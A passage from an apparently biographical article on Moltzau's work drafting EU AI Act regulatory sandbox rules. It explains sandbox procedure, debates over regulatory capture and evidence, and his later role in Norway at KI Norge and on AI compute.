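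A participant from the Norwegian tax administration asked how research could help public agencies that swing between neglecting privacy and being too cautious to use AI. Moltzau advised the agency to build its own competence and work with Norway's new research centres. He warned that modelling citizens can go badly wrong, citing the Dutch welfare scandal.

Moltzau repeatedly raised the need for policy based on evidence. Anne Flanagan, a former Irish government official who has also worked for a large AI developer, pointed out that when a technology is new, there is little evidence about its effects, and governments end up legislating for harms that have not happened yet. Flanagan saw controlled testing as one way to get the evidence sooner, and mentioned the regulatory sandboxes, for which Moltzau was then helping to write the Commission's rules.

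## Drafting rules for AI regulatory sandboxes, and the return to Norway

Moltzau worked mainly on AI regulatory sandboxes in Brussels, according to his speaker biography for *Elevating AI Oversight*, a session at the CPDP data protection conference. In a sandbox, an authority lets a company develop and test an AI system under supervision for a limited time. Some existing sandboxes give companies a technical environment to test in, some let them operate without a licence they would normally need, and some offer only legal advice. The AI Act's version combines advice with supervised testing and some protection from fines.

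### How a sandbox works under the AI Act

Article 57 of the Act requires each member state to have at least one national sandbox, either its own or one it shares with other states. Article 58 leaves the details to an implementing act, a binding measure in which the Commission sets out how to apply the law.

Suppose a start-up has built software that detects signs of skin cancer in photographs and wants to sell it to clinics. The company doesn't know how to prove that the software is accurate enough on dark skin, or whether it may train the software on old patient photographs. It applies to the national authority, which has three months to tell the company whether it has a place in the sandbox. Small companies take part for free, apart from exceptional costs.

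The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* quotes the Act's definition, under which the plan covers the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work. For the skin cancer software, the plan might include a test on several thousand archived photographs, with separate error rates for each skin type, and then three months in two clinics where a dermatologist examines every patient first.

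While the start-up trains and tests its software, the authority advises it on what the law requires and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes this stage as working through new and complex legal questions before a product reaches the market. Photographs of patients are personal data, so the data protection authority also has to take part. If the tests reveal a serious risk that nobody can reduce, the authority can suspend or end the testing.

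At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did, the results and what both sides learned. The start-up can use the report to help prove that its software complies with the Act. The bodies that check compliance must take the report into account favourably, which should speed up their work. But the start-up still has to go through the normal assessment, because the report is not an approval.

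The sandbox gives the start-up limited legal protection. As long as the start-up keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined by the authorities for breaking the AI Act. The same applies to other laws, such as privacy law, but only if the authorities responsible for those laws actively supervised the project and gave guidance. The start-up remains liable for any damage, so a patient can still sue if the software misses a melanoma during the trial and the patient is harmed as a result.

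Medical software also has to comply with the EU's rules on medical devices, which raises a further problem. A proposed reform would create separate sandboxes under those rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that the proposal does not explain how these would interact with the AI Act's sandboxes, so the start-up might have to work out which one to apply to, or whether it needs both. The article also says that sandboxes are unsuitable for authorising new technology on a large scale because they are short and tied to single projects.

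### The article with Robindra Prabhu

In 2024 Moltzau and Robindra Prabhu, who worked on AI at the welfare agency Nav, published "Castles in the Sand?" in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. "Castles in the Sand?" proposes that the public sector and academia can partner in regulatory sandboxes to help use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for the public good.

Researchers can be useful in a sandbox. If an agency tests a language model that answers questions about benefits, someone has to measure how often the answers are wrong and who gets the wrong ones. This is research, and few regulators employ many people who can do it. Researchers also publish, which could help agencies outside the sandbox learn from the tests. Sharing lessons with other agencies is a weak point of the Norwegian scheme.

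Researchers would be less useful for some of the other problems. Measuring a model's accuracy, for example, could not have given Nav the clear legal basis it lacked in the Norwegian sandbox. Researchers also want to publish error rates, which a company may regard as a trade secret. A university laboratory that relies on industry money isn't a fully independent check on industry.

Moltzau and Prabhu also made their proposal before the AI Act entered into force, so there were no results from sandboxes under the Act. Experience from older schemes like Norway's could support the idea, but those schemes dealt mostly with privacy law and only partly with the questions the AI Act raises.

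### Preparing the member states

Moltzau gave a ten-minute talk, "Regulatory sandboxes: A view from Brussels", at an online seminar on 13 November 2024, according to the University of Oulu's *Regulatory Sandboxes Under the EU AI Act* (2024). Some of the other talks had sceptical titles. Sandra Liede of Healthtech Finland asked whether sandboxes, a "policy trend", promote innovation in health at all. Mikko Rotonen of Helsinki University Hospital called data "the sand required for the sandbox". Rotonen's point applies to the skin cancer start-up, which gains little from a sandbox without photographs to test on.

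Three weeks later, on 5 December 2024, the AI Board's subgroup on sandboxes met for the first time. On the Board, representatives of the member states coordinate how they apply the Act. CPDP describes Moltzau as working directly to coordinate the subgroup. In that role he was in regular contact with the officials who had to build the sandboxes, though he could not make decisions for the states.

The member states had reasons to want common rules. A country that opens a sandbox early can attract AI companies, and one with a lenient sandbox might attract more. The states also differed greatly in technical capacity, investment and the maturity of their national rules, as *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* stresses. Without shared rules, the start-up's exit report might reflect a thorough test in one country and a few meetings in another.

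Moltzau also presented the plans in Norway. The European AI Office slides were for SKATE, a council in which the heads of Norwegian public agencies coordinate their digital work. The slides are undated, but they mention guidelines the Commission published in February 2025 and describe the code of practice as in progress until May, so he probably gave the talk in spring 2025.

Most of the presentation is a general introduction to the AI Act. The part on sandboxes covers the regional, local or sectoral ones that states may also set up, and the one that the EU's data protection supervisor may run. It also covers EUSAiR, a two-year EU-funded project that helps coordinate the sandboxes and contributes to the AI Office's work on the implementing act.

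According to one slide, Spain took the lead by talking to the Commission over several years, attracting companies from a range of fields, and sharing its progress with the other states in the subgroup. Spain's guidance for companies was to be coordinated with the AI Office. This was practical advice for Norwegian agencies, which would have to comply once the Act became part of the EEA agreement and could start early in the same way. The account was also favourable, with nothing on what Spain's sandbox cost or whether it made any product safer.

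### The draft implementing act

The Centre for Science and Policy credits Moltzau with co-writing the draft implementing act on sandboxes. This claim of shared authorship is credible, given the subgroup and the talks. But Commission drafts don't name their authors. Other departments comment on them, member states discuss them, and officials revise them many times, so it's impossible to tell which sentences Moltzau wrote.

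The Commission took public comments on the draft from December 2025 to January 2026. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), the draft requires that a system is not yet on the market and that the company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. Both conditions come from Article 57. The implementing act builds them into a procedure that should work much the same way in every country, from the criteria for choosing applicants to the rules for leaving the sandbox.

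A role for academia in the sandboxes would be consistent with the article by Moltzau and Prabhu, but it would be poor evidence that the article influenced the rules. Whoever drafted them, Article 58 of the AI Act required the Commission to provide for others besides companies and regulators, including research laboratories and "individual researchers". Negotiators had settled the content of the Act by December 2023, before the article appeared.

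How much researchers can do will depend on details such as whether they may see a company's data and publish what they find. The Act encourages their involvement but gives them no right to do either.

The Act originally required every state to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026, the date given in the slides for the Norwegian agencies. The draft of the common rules came out only eight months before that deadline, which left little time for states that had waited for it. While the Commission was drafting the rules, the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would also let the AI Office run its own sandbox at EU level.

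The implementing act took longer than the consultation might have suggested. In late May 2026 The Regulatory Review was still discussing a draft. A committee of member states has to vote on the text before the Commission can adopt it.

### Do sandboxes work?

Sandboxes came to AI from finance, where regulators have used them for about a decade to let companies try out new payment services and similar products. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists three main benefits: regulators learn to make better policy, companies learn to comply, and consumers get safer products. The evidence from finance covers only a small part of this. Studies have measured how much money participating companies raised and how many patents they obtained. A company can do well on both with a product that is useless or harmful to its customers, so these figures are weak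 evidence of public benefit.

Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A sandbox makes this easier because officials spend months helping a company with its product and may then find it hard to judge that product harshly. The authority also wants its sandbox to look successful, which requires companies to apply and to finish.

In June 2025, at the Internet Governance Forum, Moltzau presented exit reports as a source of evidence for policymakers. He spoke about sandboxes at greater length in a session on developing countries, discussing cross-border cooperation and what Europe could learn from sandboxes elsewhere (Digital Watch, *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries*). Natalie Cohen of the OECD said in the same session that a sandbox is only one way for a regulator to experiment, and that it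 needs clear policy goals and a plan for ending it.

Moltzau had already taken part in this wider exchange. The Datasphere Initiative's report *Sandboxes for AI*, published in February 2025, thanks him as a contributor in a personal capacity, alongside an official from Singapore's digital regulator.

Exit reports could fill some of the gap that finance left. A good one records what went wrong as well as what the company achieved, and a hundred of them would show which parts of the law cause the most trouble. But under Article 57, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and even the Commission and the AI Board need the company's consent to read it. A company whose system failed badly has good reason to refuse, so the available reports would mostly describe successes and give too favourable a picture. The authorities must also publish yearly reports on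 their sandboxes, or at least summaries. These help a little, but in them the authorities are reporting on their own work.

Norway's Data Protection Authority is a better test of the worry about capture than finance is, because its sandbox has dealt with AI since 2020. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, studied it to see what Europe could learn for the AI Act. They describe a regulator that moved from watchdog towards partner, and conflicts between the two roles. The critics are therefore right that working closely with developers changes how a regulator sees its job, even in a country with a well-established privacy authority.

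The Norwegian case is also reassuring in some respects. The authority gave advice but never exempted anyone from privacy law, so even a captured regulator would have had little to give away. It has also published final reports from its projects, which let outsiders check the advice. The AI Act's sandboxes offer companies more, including protection from fines, and let them keep more to themselves, so it would be risky to assume that they will go equally well.

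None of this shows whether sandboxes benefit the public. Paul and Åm studied the regulator's role, and a study of that kind can't establish whether the systems that went through the sandbox treat people better than they otherwise would have. That would require comparing them with similar systems that never entered a sandbox. *From Blueprint to Reality*, a report by the Brussels AI research institute FARI, reviews existing sandboxes alongside the new rules. Such reviews are useful for design, but the comparison would need researchers with access to the systems, which is perhaps the best argument for the partnership that Moltzau and Prabhu proposed.

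### Back in Norway

Moltzau returned to Norway between June 2025, when he was still speaking as a member of the AI Office, and May 2026. A first posting of two years would have run until June 2026, so he probably left at or shortly before its end.

According to Kragh, KI Norge is to help businesses and public bodies adopt AI and to speed up its use. The government also wants it to offer an AI sandbox where Norwegian companies can try out their systems. The sandbox work is close to what Moltzau did in Brussels, although his own recorded assignment is different.

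KI Norge is a national body whose role is to help, like the coordinating unit Moltzau recommended in his submission to the government a few years earlier. The government chose another agency, the communications authority Nkom, to coordinate supervision of the AI Act, which fits Moltzau's condition that the unit should not issue fines.

Unlike the unit Moltzau proposed, which was only for the public sector, KI Norge also serves private companies. It emphasises getting more people to use AI, while his proposal put more weight on tracking what the state was already doing. He had also asked for the unit "immediately", but KI Norge was still being built in mid-2026, about two and a half years later.

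Keeping help separate from punishment will be harder in a sandbox. A company joins partly because it wants to know that it won't be fined, and only the supervisors can promise that. KI Norge will have to involve them, along with the Data Protection Authority whenever a project uses personal data.

Nothing indicates that the government took the idea from Moltzau. In 2024 the National Audit Office criticised the weak coordination of AI, Britain already had a central office of this kind, and the AI Act required Norway to organise its authorities. He could well have been one of many people who asked for much the same thing.

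The Centre for Science and Policy lists his title at Digdir as "Co-rapporteur on AI Compute". A rapporteur writes up the findings of a group or an inquiry, so the title suggests that he and at least one other person are preparing an assessment or recommendations. The subject is Norway's computing capacity for AI, meaning the specialised processors and data centres that researchers, companies and public bodies need to train and run models.

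A country can build this capacity itself, rent it from large American cloud companies or share it with others. Moltzau's slides for the Norwegian agencies listed European sources of computing power for developing AI systems: the "AI Factories" and the joint supercomputing programme EuroHPC. National machines are expensive and age quickly, renting puts sensitive data and prices partly under foreign control, and users of shared machines have to wait their turn.

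Computing power also uses a lot of electricity, which brings Moltzau back to the subject of his Copenhagen thesis and of the OECD expert group on compute and climate. Norway has plentiful hydropower, but data centres compete for it with households and heavy industry, so an estimate of how much computing capacity the country needs has to include who would use it and what they would lack without it.
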